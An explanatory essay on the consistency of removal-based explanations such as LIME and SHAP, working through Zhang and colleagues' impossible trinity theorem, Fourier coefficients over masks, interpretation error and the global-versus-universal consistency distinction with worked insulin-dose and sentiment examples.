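# Global and universal consistency of explanations, and the place of removal-based methods

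## Explaining a prediction by removing parts of the input

In machine learning, an explanation of a prediction describes how the parts of an input led a model to its output. Roughly, an explanation is consistent if it still holds when the input changes. Here, global consistency applies to explanations that refer only to the input's own features, while universal consistency also covers explanations that refer to things the input does not contain, such as a word missing from a sentence. Even global consistency is hard to achieve. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) observe in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* that the predominant methods, such as SHAP and LIME, which work by removing parts of the input, concentrate on the original input and often give inconsistent results once it changes.

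A model is a function, usually written f, that a computer has fitted to data. It takes an input, such as a patient's record, and returns an output, such as a dose or the probability of a disease. The features of an input are its separate pieces, such as one test result, one word of a film review, or one patch of an image. The output for one input is a prediction.

A person can read a small model directly. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Nobody can read a deep neural network that way, so researchers use post-hoc explanations, which leave the model unchanged and represent it with a much simpler function g, called a surrogate. Very often g is a list of weights, one per feature, which a reader can add up.

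### Three choices, 26 methods

To find out what a feature contributes, one can withhold it and see how the output changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) noticed that 26 published methods rest on this idea, although their inventors had described them in different terms and often for different kinds of model. They named these methods removal-based explanations and traced the reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every circumstance but one. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) still uses this grouping to organise the field.

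According to Covert, Lundberg and Lee, three choices fully determine a removal-based method: how to remove features, which model behaviour to observe while features are missing, and how to summarise the observations in a form a person can understand. The choices are independent, so any way of removing features can be combined with any behaviour and any summary. They built more than 60 new methods by recombining parts of existing ones.

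Two old methods illustrate the scheme, and *Removal-based explanations*, lecture slides by Covert and Lee (2022), compares them. Both remove a single feature, but they differ in how they remove it and what they measure. A permutation test, which comes from work on random forests, shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and measures how much accuracy the model loses. Occlusion, which comes from work on image networks, sets one patch of one image to zero and measures how much the prediction for that image changes.

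That second difference affects what an explanation describes. Eight of the methods that Covert and colleagues list, including permutation tests, give "global" explanations. They measure behaviour over a whole dataset, and their scores describe the model in general. The rest, including LIME and the standard form of SHAP, give "local" explanations, each of which covers a single input.

### How to take a feature away

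Most models cannot run with a gap in the input. A network that expects a thousand pixels needs a thousand numbers, so removal is nearly always a simulation, and something has to stand where the feature was. The common ways of doing it are these:

- Set the feature to zero, as occlusion does.
- Set it to a default value, such as mid-grey for a patch of an image or the feature's average over the data.
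- Blur it, which works only for images.
- Stretch the neighbouring pixels over it, again only for images.
- Swap in values from other rows of a dataset and average the model's outputs, as Kernel SHAP does.
- Swap in only values that plausibly go with the features still present, and average again.
- Have a generative model paint in a replacement.
- Train a separate model for every set of remaining features, so that no replacement is necessary.

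Some of these methods do not fully remove a feature. Covert and colleagues' formal test requires that a removed feature's original value have no effect on the result. Blurring fails because a blurred mountain is still recognisable. LIME's procedure for tabular data also fails, because it draws the replacement from values other than the original, so the original still affects which values can be drawn. Replacing a feature with zero passes the test but can mislead, because zero is an ordinary value for many models (a black pixel, for example) and carries information of its own.

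For a model that estimates probabilities or averages, they argue that only the sixth option, drawing replacements that fit the remaining features, agrees with both the laws of probability and the real distribution of the data. This is hard to do because it requires knowing how every group of features depends on every other. Kernel SHAP therefore ignores the dependence. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes how the method fills in the removed features with values from rows of a background dataset. If the entry "pregnant: no" is removed from a male patient's record, the method may well replace it with "yes", and the model then produces an output for a patient who cannot exist. The paper also cites earlier work in which an adversary exploits such unrealistic inputs to hide a biased model behind harmless-looking LIME and SHAP explanations.

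### Masks and the insulin example

Once the input and the way of removing features are fixed, only the choice of which features to keep can vary. A mask records whether each feature is kept or removed. There are 2ⁿ possible masks for n features, so a review of 20 words has a little over a million. Zhang and colleagues point out that a removal-based method can therefore treat the model as a function of masks alone, even if the model's real inputs are continuous numbers, because the method uses only the model's output for each mask.

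They illustrate their concern with a diabetic patient who has three positive signals, A, B and C, from various tests. An AI system recommends 4 units of insulin and gives the signals weights of 1, 1 and 2. The doctor then asks about a patient with A and B but not C. Those weights add up to 2 units for this patient, but the system recommends 3 and now gives A and B a weight of 1.5 each.

The story doesn't specify the model's other outputs, so the table below fills them in with invented values that fit the story's figures. It lists the dose for each of the eight masks.

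| Signals kept | Units of insulin |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| C | 2 |
| A and B | 3 |
| A and C | 4 |
| B and C | 4 |
| A, B and C | 4 |

How much insulin a signal adds depends on which other signals are present. A or B alone adds 1 unit, but the two together add 3, and a patient who already has C and one other signal gets no more insulin for the third.

With a table like this, the first two choices are settled and only the summary remains, but that choice greatly affects the scores. Occlusion compares the full input with the input minus one signal, so A scores 4 − 4 = 0, B scores 0 and C scores 4 − 3 = 1. A doctor who read those scores would conclude that A and B are irrelevant, although together they produce 3 units without C. The reverse method adds each signal on its own to an empty record and gives scores of 1, 1 and 2. RISE, a method for images, scores a feature by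 the average output over the masks that keep it, which gives 3, 3 and 3.5. All three methods correctly summarize the same eight numbers, but occlusion and its reverse each use only a few of the masks, so they miss how the signals work together.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It is model-agnostic because it needs only the model's outputs. In the paper's opening example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

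LIME first represents the input as parts a person can understand. A text becomes a list of its words, each marked present or absent, whatever numerical encoding the model uses. An image becomes a set of super-pixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME then generates random masks. For each one, it randomly chooses how many parts to keep and which ones, builds the reduced input and runs the model on it. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) explains that, for text, this usually means deleting words from a sentence and seeing how the classifier's confidence changes.

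Each reduced input z gets a weight according to its distance D from the original x,

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

so that a sentence with one word missing counts for more than a sentence with only one word left. The number σ sets how fast the weight falls off. LIME then looks for the linear function g that makes the weighted sum of squared errors

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

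as small as possible, where z′ is the mask that produced z. To keep the result readable it allows only K features a non-zero weight, choosing them first and fitting their weights afterwards. Those weights are the explanation.

Explaining a prediction by removing parts of the input can reveal problems with a classifier that its accuracy does not. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. But LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

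The linear fit does not have to match the model on any particular input, though, even the one it is meant to explain. Suppose that LIME used all eight insulin masks and weighted them equally. The best linear fit then has a constant of 0 and weights of 1.25 for A, 1.25 for B and 2.25 for C, which add up to 4.75 units for the patient's full input, while the model predicted 4. LIME's real weighting favours masks near the full input, which brings the fit closer to the model there but also changes the feature weights. Covert and colleagues show that if only the full input and the inputs with one feature missing count, the linear fit reproduces occlusion's scores, in this case 0, 0 and 1. So the explanation depends heavily on σ, a setting that the user picks and that has nothing to do with the patient.

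Another limit is that the masks are a random sample, so a second run can return different weights. A list of parts also cannot explain every behaviour. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no combination of present and absent super-pixels can explain.

### SHAP and the Shapley value

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, uses a method from cooperative game theory to summarize the effects of removing features. In 1951 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how a group of players should divide what they have earned together. He proposed having the players join one at a time and giving each player the amount by which the total rises when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. In SHAP, the features are the players and the prediction is the total they divide.

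Write N for the set of all n features and v(S) for the model's output when only the features in S are kept. SHAP defines v(S) as the average output over the data, given the known values of those features; in practice the program approximates it by swapping in background values. The Shapley value of feature i is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

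The bracketed term is what feature i adds when the features in S are already present. The fraction is the share of all n! orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Three signals can arrive in six orders. The next table gives what each signal adds to the insulin dose on arrival.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 3 |
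| B, A, C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The averages are the weights from the doctor's story, 1, 1 and 2, and they sum to 4. This is no accident of the numbers. In every row the signals take the dose from 0, the output with nothing kept, to 4, the output with everything kept, so every row sums to 4 and the averages must as well. In general,

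$$\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing).$$

The weights and the starting value v(∅) add up to the model's output on the original input. This property is called exactness. Game theorists call it efficiency, Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy, and other authors call it completeness.

Lundberg and Lee give a reason to prefer these weights. Among all explanations that assign one weight to each feature and add them up, only the Shapley values are exact, give zero to features that are absent from the input, and satisfy a condition that Lundberg and Lee call "consistency". Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its weight must not go down. This condition compares two models on one input, so it has no bearing on whether an explanation still holds when the input changes.

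They also show how close SHAP is to LIME. Take LIME's regression, drop the limit on the number of features, and weight each mask that keeps the set S by

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

The linear fit then returns the Shapley values, and the method is called Kernel SHAP. For the full and empty masks, the denominator is zero and the weight infinite, so the fit must match the model exactly at those two points. On the insulin table, the other six masks each get a weight of 1/3, and the best linear fit through 0 and 4 again has coefficients 1, 1 and 2. Kernel SHAP and LIME differ here mostly in the weighting, which LIME sets by rule of thumb.

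The exact weights are hard to compute because the formula runs over every subset of features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the computation is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method stays fast as the number of features grows. Programs therefore sample masks or orders of arrival, or use the structure of a particular kind of model, such as decision trees, for which a fast exact algorithm exists. The same survey lists complaints about the weights themselves, including that they are sensitive to correlated features and sometimes misleading about which features matter.

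Exactness also ties the weights only to the model's output on the original input, as Zhang and colleagues stress, and ignores inputs with some features missing. For example, the weights of A and B add up to 2 units, but the model recommends 3 units for a patient with only those two signals.

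## What consistency requires and why it conflicts with exactness

The doctor who asked about a patient with signals A and B but not C ran into two problems. The weights on the screen predicted the wrong dose for that patient, which is a failure of exactness away from the original input. Then the weights changed, which is a failure of consistency.

SHAP is exact on whatever input it explains, so if the old weights give the wrong total for a new patient, running SHAP on that patient must produce different weights. When only signals A and B are present, they can be added in two orders. Whichever comes first adds 1 unit and the other adds 2, so each averages 1.5. The next table repeats this calculation for every patient with at least one signal.

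| Signals the patient has | Model's dose | SHAP's weights for this patient | Dose predicted by the original weights 1, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 4 | A 1, B 1, C 2 | 4 |
| A and B | 3 | A 1.5, B 1.5 | 2 |
| A and C | 4 | A 1.5, C 2.5 | 3 |
| B and C | 4 | B 1.5, C 2.5 | 3 |
| A | 1 | A 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | B 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | C 2 | 2 |

The original weights fail for every patient with exactly two signals, and those are the rows where SHAP's weights change.

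The same thing happens with real models. Zhang and colleagues used SHAP to explain how a network judged a film review, and SHAP gave the word "very" a weight of 15.0%. Deleting "very" lowered the network's output by only 6.6%. The weights of the other words also changed a lot after the deletion.

Such a gap can arise without a bug. SHAP's weight for "very" averages what the word adds over all the orders in which words can be added, while deleting it from the full sentence measures only what it adds when it is added last. Similarly, signal C has a weight of 2, but removing it from the full record lowers the dose by 1. Still, a reader who sees 15.0% next to a word will probably expect the output to fall by about that much if the word is removed.

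### The definition

Zhang and colleagues make the requirement precise in their Definition 3.2. An interpretation algorithm 𝒜 takes a model f and an input x and returns a surrogate 𝒜(f, x). The surrogate must come from a set 𝒢 of functions that a person can read, such as linear functions. The algorithm is consistent with respect to f if 𝒜(f, x) is the same function for every x in the input space 𝒳. In symbols,

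$$\exists\, g \in \mathcal{G} \;\; \forall x \in \mathcal{X}: \quad \mathcal{A}(f,x) = g.$$

The formula requires a single g that works for every x. If g could depend on x, any method would satisfy the formula, because every method returns something for each input. In the removal-based setting, 𝒳 is the set of 2ⁿ masks of one original input, so the definition compares the explanation of a review with the explanations of its cut-down versions, not with those of other people's reviews.

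Read literally, the definition is very strict. A change in the third decimal place of one weight violates it, and LIME can violate it even when the input stays the same, because two runs draw different random masks. SHAP would also violate it, even on a model that simply adds up its signals, because SHAP gives an absent feature a weight of zero, so C's weight drops from 2 to 0 when C is removed. Zhang and colleagues can't have meant to count this as a violation, because they consider SHAP consistent on models that are plain sums. The sensible reading compares only the weights of features that both scenarios contain, as the table above does.

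Consistency and exactness are each easy to achieve alone, but hard to achieve together. A method that gives every word a weight of zero, whatever the model, is perfectly consistent, however inaccurate those weights are. A method that returns the constant function "4 units" for the full patient and "3 units" for the patient without C is exact both times but explains nothing.

### The impossible trinity theorem

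Zhang and colleagues prove that a post-hoc explanation cannot be interpretable, exact and consistent all at once, and they call this the impossible trinity. The formal statement assumes a set ℱ of models that includes all the simple functions in 𝒢 and at least one function outside it. Then for any interpretation algorithm 𝒜 there is a model f in ℱ such that either 𝒜 is not consistent with respect to f, or 𝒜(f, x) differs from f on some x. The proof is short:

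1. Pick a model f that belongs to ℱ but not to 𝒢.
2. Suppose that 𝒜 is consistent with respect to f. Then it returns one function g for every x, and g belongs to 𝒢.
3. Suppose that 𝒜 is also exact on every x. Then g(x) = f(x) for every x.
4. Two functions that agree on every input are the same function, so g = f. But g belongs to 𝒢 and f does not, which is a contradiction.

The argument works for any f outside 𝒢, so the conflict arises for every model that isn't simple, which is a stronger result than the one stated.

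The contradiction can be found by hand in the insulin table. Let 𝒢 be the linear functions, with a constant and one weight per signal. To be exact for the patient with no signals, the function must have a constant of 0. To be exact for the patients with A alone and B alone, it must give each signal a weight of 1. It then predicts 2 units for the patient with both signals, but the model gives 3. The doctor's what-if question concerned one of these scenarios, and changing the weights to correct the prediction there would make the prediction for another scenario wrong.

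Giving up any one of the three properties makes it possible to have the other two. The original network, used as its own explanation, is consistent and exact but unreadable. Shapley values are readable and exact for the input they explain, but they change from one scenario to the next.

### Loosening the premises

The theorem assumes exact equality, one function for all scenarios, and a model outside the simple class. Each assumption can be relaxed, with different results.

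A doctor who can accept an error of half a unit can have a consistent linear explanation. The function 0.5 + A + B + 2C, where each letter is 1 if the patient has that signal and 0 if not, is off by exactly half a unit in all eight scenarios. No linear function has a smaller worst error. Any linear function gives the same total for scenarios AB and AC as for ABC and A, because each pair contains two As, one B and one C. The model gives 3 + 4 = 7 for the first pair and 4 + 1 = 5 for the second. The sizes of a linear function's errors in these four scenarios must add up to at least that difference of 2, so at least one error must be half a unit or more.

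The set of scenarios can also be smaller. Suppose the doctor only wants to know what happens when one signal is missing. The function 3 + C correctly gives 4 units for the full patient, 3 without C, and 4 without A or without B. More generally, a linear function of n features has n + 1 adjustable numbers, and there are n + 1 scenarios with at most one feature missing, so some linear function always fits them exactly. The theorem therefore doesn't justify SHAP's result for the word "very", since occlusion computes weights that correctly predict the effect of deleting any one word from that review. But such a fit can be wrong when more features are missing. For example, 3 + C wrongly predicts 3 units of insulin for a patient with no signals.

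The explanation could instead use more than one function. Weights of 1, 1 and 2 are correct for every patient with no signals, one signal or all three, and weights of 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5 are correct for every patient with exactly two. These two short lists cover the whole table, but a doctor must also know which one applies. The lists and the rule for choosing between them together form a single nonlinear function. Whether such an explanation still counts as simple depends on the reader.

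That leaves the boundary of the simple class. If products of signals are allowed, the formula

$$f = A + B + 2C + AB + AC + BC - 3ABC$$

reproduces all eight doses. A reader who finds this formula acceptable has put the model inside 𝒢, and the theorem no longer applies to it. The trouble is that a formula of this kind can need a term for every combination of features, so for a review of 20 words it can have more than a million.

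Zhang and colleagues argue that an infinitely large language model, trained on unlimited text with no remaining error and perfectly aligned to be truthful, would be interpretable, exact and consistent because it would serve as its own explanation. They note that this doesn't violate the theorem, since the surrogate and the model are the same function. The proposition is hard to use because its proof takes interpretability more or less directly from the assumptions, and because the paper elsewhere uses the original network as an example of an explanation that is exact and consistent but not interpretable.

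### When the model is complicated

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that we can avoid the conflict by giving up consistency and accepting a new explanation for each input. It starts from the informal conjecture that a model that admits useful local explanations for all data points must already be simple. This resembles the trinity theorem, but it doesn't require the explanations to agree with one another.

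To prove a version of it, Günther and colleagues had to define "useful". Their definition involves an auditor who initially knows only the model's function class, such as decision trees. The auditor learns the model's prediction for one input and discards every tree that predicts something else there. Then the auditor receives the explanation and discards every tree that would have produced a different one. The explanation is informative if this second step reduces the complexity of the remaining set. They measure this by Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the functions in a set can fit random noise.

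By this standard, SHAP is not informative about decision trees in general, though it is about shallow ones. This fits with earlier results showing that SHAP and LIME recover the true coefficients of linear models. The known guarantees therefore mainly cover the models that least need explaining. A SHAP explanation that is not informative in this technical sense may still rule out some trees, but the remaining trees can behave in as many different ways as before, so the auditor learns little about what the model does elsewhere.

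Günther and colleagues propose, as one remedy, requiring local stability, meaning that the developer vouches for the explanation throughout a region around the input. This is close to asking for consistency over a small set of scenarios. They arrive at it from a different direction, by asking what an outsider can learn, which lends some support to the idea that consistency is more than tidiness.

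### A theorem close to a definition

An obvious objection to the trinity theorem is that its conclusion is nearly true by definition. The theorem takes "interpretable" to mean "belongs to 𝒢" and assumes that the model lies outside 𝒢. The proof then needs only the fact that a function outside a set cannot equal a function inside it, and uses nothing specific to neural networks, Shapley values or removing features.

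This is correct as a point about the proof. The theorem also doesn't show how large the error is. It applies equally to a model that differs from a linear function by a millionth of a unit on one mask and to a model that no linear function comes close to matching. The theorem alone is therefore not evidence that SHAP is seriously wrong about a particular network.

The theorem rules out a perfect score for any model worth explaining, so Zhang and colleagues propose a measure of how far an explanation falls short. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses the same proof structure with a different notion of simplicity. It defines a function's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that computes it, known as Kolmogorov complexity. Any explanation with a shorter program than the model's must differ from the model somewhere, because a perfect match would be the same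 function and therefore have the same complexity.

Rao then defines an error function that gives, for each program length, the smallest error any explanation of that length can achieve. The error never rises as the permitted length grows, and it reaches zero when the length reaches the model's own complexity. No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can plot this curve for a real network, but a version of it can be calculated for a table of masks.

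Other negative results about feature scores don't depend on this argument. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) mentions two, a "no free lunch" theorem by Han and colleagues and work by Bilodeau and colleagues on whether faithful scores are possible. So there would still be reason for general pessimism about such scores even if the trinity theorem were dismissed as a truism.

### The Fourier expansion over masks

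To measure the shortfall, Zhang and colleagues rewrite the model as a sum of simple pieces. They code a mask as a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ, with +1 for a feature that is kept and −1 for one that is removed. For every set S of features they define

$$\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i,$$

which is +1 if the mask removes an even number of the features in S and −1 if it removes an odd number. For the empty set it is always 1. Any function of the masks then has exactly one expansion

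$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \hat f_S\, \chi_S(x), \qquad \hat f_S = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x} f(x)\,\chi_S(x).$$

This is the Fourier expansion, and the numbers f̂_S are its coefficients. The coefficient for the empty set is the average dose over all eight masks, 19/8 = 2.375. The coefficient for A is half the difference between the average dose with A and the average dose without it, (3 − 1.75)/2 = 0.625. The coefficients for sets of two or more describe interactions, which a sum of separate effects cannot reproduce.

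| Set S | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| empty set | 2.375 |
| A | 0.625 |
| B | 0.625 |
| C | 1.125 |
| A and B | −0.125 |
| A and C | −0.125 |
| B and C | −0.125 |
| A, B and C | −0.375 |

For the full patient, every χ equals 1, so the coefficients should add up to the dose. The first four total 4.75 and the rest total −0.75, which gives the dose, 4.

Averaged over all masks, the product of two different χ's is 0 and the square of each χ is 1. The average of f(x)² over the masks therefore equals the sum of the squared coefficients, which is Parseval's identity. If we apply this to the difference between a model and its surrogate, we can write the average squared error over all 2ⁿ masks as a sum over terms and see how much each term contributes.

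### Interpretation error

The interpretation error between a model f and a surrogate g is their average distance over a stated set of scenarios. Zhang and colleagues define it as

$$\mathbb{I}_{p,\mu}(f,g) = \left(\int_{\mathcal{X}} |f(x)-g(x)|^p \, d\mu(x)\right)^{1/p}.$$

Here μ sets how much each scenario counts, and p sets how heavily large errors count compared with small ones. If p is 2 and every mask counts equally, this is the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error across masks.

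SHAP's surrogate for the full patient is A + B + 2C. It is off by 1 unit on AB, AC and BC, and right on the other five masks. The mean squared error is 3/8, so the interpretation error is √0.375, or about 0.61.

The best linear surrogate under this measure keeps the constant and the three single-signal terms from the Fourier table and drops the others. Converted from +1 and −1 back to present and absent, it is 1.25A + 1.25B + 2.25C with a constant of 0. LIME's regression gave the same numbers when all eight masks counted equally. By Parseval's identity, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the four dropped coefficients, 3 × 0.125² + 0.375² = 0.1875. The interpretation error is the square root of this, about 0.43.

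Adding more terms gives a small version of Rao's curve:

| Terms in the surrogate | Number of terms | Interpretation error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant only | 1 | 1.49 |
| Constant and single signals | 4 | 0.43 |
| The above and all pairs | 7 | 0.375 |
| All terms | 8 | 0 |

The single signals account for most of the improvement. The three pairs add very little, and if there is room for only one more term, the triple is the better choice because it brings the error down to 0.22 without them. The error reaches zero only when the surrogate has as many terms as the table has rows, and by then it is no simpler for the doctor to use than the table.

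The shortfall is also subject to an uncertainty principle that Zhang and colleagues take from the mathematics of functions on masks. If a surrogate differs from the model at all, the number of masks on which they differ multiplied by the number of Fourier terms in which they differ is at least 2ⁿ. A surrogate that gets every term right except one is therefore wrong on every mask. For example, the seven-term surrogate in the table lacks only the triple term, but it is off by 0.375 in all eight scenarios. This result doesn't follow from the definitions in the way the trinity theorem does.

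### Truthfulness

Some of a surrogate's error is unavoidable, because the permitted terms cannot express the whole model. The rest comes from choosing the wrong coefficients for the terms it has. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with the truthful gap. Let V be the set of functions that the chosen simple terms can express. The gap is the surrogate's squared error minus the smallest squared error that any function in V can achieve:

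$$\mathbb{T}_V(f,g) = \lVert f-g\rVert^2 - \inf_{v \in V}\lVert f-v\rVert^2.$$

A surrogate is truthful for V if the gap is zero. With C standing for the collection of permitted sets S, Parseval's identity reduces the formula to

$$\mathbb{T}_V(f,g) = \sum_{S \in C} \bigl(\hat f_S - \hat g_S\bigr)^2.$$

The surrogate has no terms outside C, so those terms add the same amount to its error as to the error of the best function in V, and they cancel in the subtraction.

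In SHAP's surrogate for the insulin table, the constant term is 2 instead of the model's 2.375, and each single-signal term is 0.125 too small. The truthful gap for linear functions is therefore 0.375² + 3 × 0.125² = 0.1875, which is half of SHAP's total squared error of 0.375. This half comes from the choice of weights, and the other half comes from using a linear function. The surrogate 1.25A + 1.25B + 2.25C avoids the error from the weights, so its truthful gap is zero. Zhang and colleagues remark that LIME as normally run is not truthful in this sense, because it doesn't sample the masks uniformly.

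They describe a truthful surrogate as one that conveys something true without conveying the whole truth. Here, a weight of 1.25 for A is correct as an average. Adding A raises the dose by 1 for a patient with no other signals, by 2 for a patient with only B, by 2 for a patient with only C and by 0 for a patient with both, and the mean of these is 1.25. But for the patient with all three signals, this truthful surrogate predicts 4.75 units instead of 4, while SHAP, which is not truthful, predicts the correct dose.

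Truthfulness also depends on the terms allowed. If V includes pairs as well as single signals, the same linear surrogate has a gap of 0.047, because it leaves out the model's small pair effects.

The following table compares the four linear surrogates discussed so far. A method would count as consistent if it returned the same one of these for every scenario.

| Surrogate | Root-mean-square error | Mean absolute error | Largest error | Exact scenarios | Truthful gap |
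|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + 2C (SHAP) | 0.61 | 0.375 | 1 | 5 of 8 | 0.19 |
| 1.25A + 1.25B + 2.25C | 0.43 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1 of 8 | 0 |
| 0.5 + A + B + 2C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 of 8 | 0.06 |
| 3 + C | 1.62 | 1.125 | 3 | 4 of 8 | 2.44 |

The truthful surrogate necessarily has the lowest root-mean-square error, but it only ties with SHAP on mean absolute error. SHAP is exactly right most often, in one more scenario than 3 + C. SHAP's weights with half a unit added give the smallest maximum error. Which explanation is most faithful depends on which kind of error matters, and for insulin that is presumably the largest error.

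The choice of scenarios matters at least as much. Counting all masks equally simplifies the algebra, but for a review of 20 words a typical mask deletes about half of them, so most of the surrogate's score comes from text that nobody would write. Zhang and colleagues accept that explaining a model over the whole input space is usually unnecessary, and their experiments measure the error within a neighbourhood of the input, limited by how many parts are missing. If the neighbourhood allows at most one missing signal, the insulin ranking changes again. The surrogate 3 + C has no error there, the truthful one has an error of 0.57, and SHAP's has 0.87.

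## Global and universal consistency: the two definitions

In the insulin table, every scenario was a mask of one patient's record, and every explanation referred only to A, B and C, the signals this patient had. An explanation can also refer to something the patient lacks. A doctor might say, for example, that the dose is only 4 units because there is no infection. Testing that statement requires patients who have an infection, and none of the eight masks describes such a patient.

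Zhang and colleagues discuss this difference in one short paragraph, in Section 5 of the May 2023 version of their paper and Appendix E of the October 2023 version. They limit global consistency to explanations that use the input's own features, while universal consistency also covers other features or concepts. In their example, explaining the sentence "I am happy" by the absence of the word "very" belongs to the universal setting, because "very" is not in the sentence. They place removal-based explanations in the global setting and call universal consistency harder to achieve.

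The paper defines consistency formally, but it doesn't separately define universal consistency or use it in any theorem or experiment. The example also doesn't make clear what the missing "very" is meant to explain. Presumably a model has rated the sentence as positive, but less positive than "I am very happy".

### "Global" means all masks of one input

Covert and colleagues use "global" for explanations that cover a whole dataset, but a globally consistent explanation in Zhang and colleagues' sense covers only the masks of one input. Global consistency therefore allows two patients with different records to receive very different weights for signal A.

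Even the widest neighbourhood in the text experiments contains only versions of one text with some or all of its words deleted. The October 2023 version also has a theorem comparing several "locally consistent" surrogates, each covering some of the masks, with one "globally consistent" surrogate that covers them all.

### Vocabulary and scenarios

The two settings differ in what their explanations refer to. Consistency concerns what happens when the case changes, so a definition must also state which changes count. An invented model shows that these are separate choices. It scores how positive a sentence is, starting at 50 points. It adds 30 if the sentence contains "happy" and another 15 if it contains both "happy" and "very", so "I am happy" scores 80 and "I am very happy" scores 95.

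The table compares two explanations of the score for "I am happy". One uses only words from the sentence, and the other also uses "very".

| Explanation | The eight masks of "I am happy" | The same sentences with "very" added |
|---|---|---|
| 50, plus 30 for "happy" | Always right | Predicts 80 for "I am very happy", but the model gives 95 |
| 50, plus 30 for "happy", plus 15 for "happy" with "very" | Always right, but the 15 points never apply | Always right |

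A method that returns the short explanation for all eight masks is globally consistent, and in this case also exact. Universal consistency requires something like the longer explanation, checked on sentences with and without "very".

The table's other two combinations have no names. An explanation limited to the sentence's own words can be checked on sentences with other words, where the short explanation fails. An explanation that uses "very" can be checked on the eight masks alone, but then the reference to "very" has no effect. The explanation could give "very" minus 500 points instead of plus 15 and still be right on every mask. Adding terms to an explanation's vocabulary therefore matters only if the scenarios vary what those terms refer to, which is probably why Zhang and colleagues treat the two choices as one.

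The following reconstruction, which is not in their paper, separates the choices. Let Σ be a set of scenarios. Let w₁, …, wₘ be the concepts that the explanation may use, each with a value in every scenario. The concept "contains 'very'", for example, has the value 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A reader turns the explanation into a prediction for a scenario s by looking up these values and combining them according to some rule h:

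$$g(s) = h\bigl(w_1(s), \dots, w_m(s)\bigr).$$

A method is consistent for this vocabulary and these scenarios if it returns the same surrogate function g for every s in Σ.

For global consistency, the concepts record which of the input's n features are present, and Σ contains the input's 2ⁿ masks. Universal consistency adds at least one concept, and Σ includes scenarios in which its value differs. In both cases, two scenarios with the same values for every concept must receive the same prediction. With only "I", "am" and "happy" in the vocabulary, no explanation can distinguish "I am happy" from "I am very happy".

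Zhang and colleagues' formal definition of consistency in general allows both choices, because it doesn't fix the input space 𝒳 or the set 𝒢 of readable functions. The proof of the impossible trinity theorem doesn't require the scenarios to be masks either, so the theorem also applies to universal consistency.

Neither the reconstruction nor the original paragraph settles how many scenarios the universal case should include. The smallest useful set for the example adds only "very", which gives the 16 masks of "I am very happy". A larger set would allow inserting any one word anywhere. The network that Zhang and colleagues use for text has a vocabulary of up to 25,000 words, and a three-word sentence has four places to insert one, so this set has about 100,000 sentences. The word "universal" suggests a still larger set, perhaps every possible text. An explanation can succeed on the smallest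 set and fail on the others. For example, adding "very" to "I am not happy" would probably not raise a real model's score.

An explanation's setting also depends on the starting input. If the input is "I am very happy", then "very" is one of its words and "I am happy" is one of its masks. The longer explanation in the table is then a globally consistent explanation of "I am very happy", although it goes beyond the vocabulary of "I am happy".

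### Sorting some difficult cases

SHAP weights refer only to the input's own features, but a list of weights does not by itself give predictions for other scenarios. Zhang and colleagues faced this problem when testing Shapley interaction indices, which extend Shapley values by also scoring groups of features. They note that the indices' inventors did not specify how to apply them to neighbouring inputs. They therefore supplied a rule, which they call a "global extension". It starts from the model's output with all features removed and adds the scores of all the features and groups that are present.

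For the insulin patient, this rule gives the surrogate A + B + 2C, which is wrong for a patient with only A and B. Another reader could take the weight of A as its average contribution over all orders of adding the signals. This reading implies no prediction for that patient, so the actual dose does not contradict the weights. SHAP weights belong to the global setting only if the reader adds them up, and adding them up does not guarantee that they are consistent.

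Whether the explanation "there is no 'very'" belongs to the universal setting depends on what counts as a feature. Some text models represent a sentence as a list of all the words in a dictionary, each marked 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. "I am happy" then has the feature "very: 0", and an explanation that mentions it uses only the input's own features. Medical records often work this way. In Ribeiro and colleagues' flu example, LIME could list the absence of fatigue as evidence because the patient's record had an entry for fatigue.

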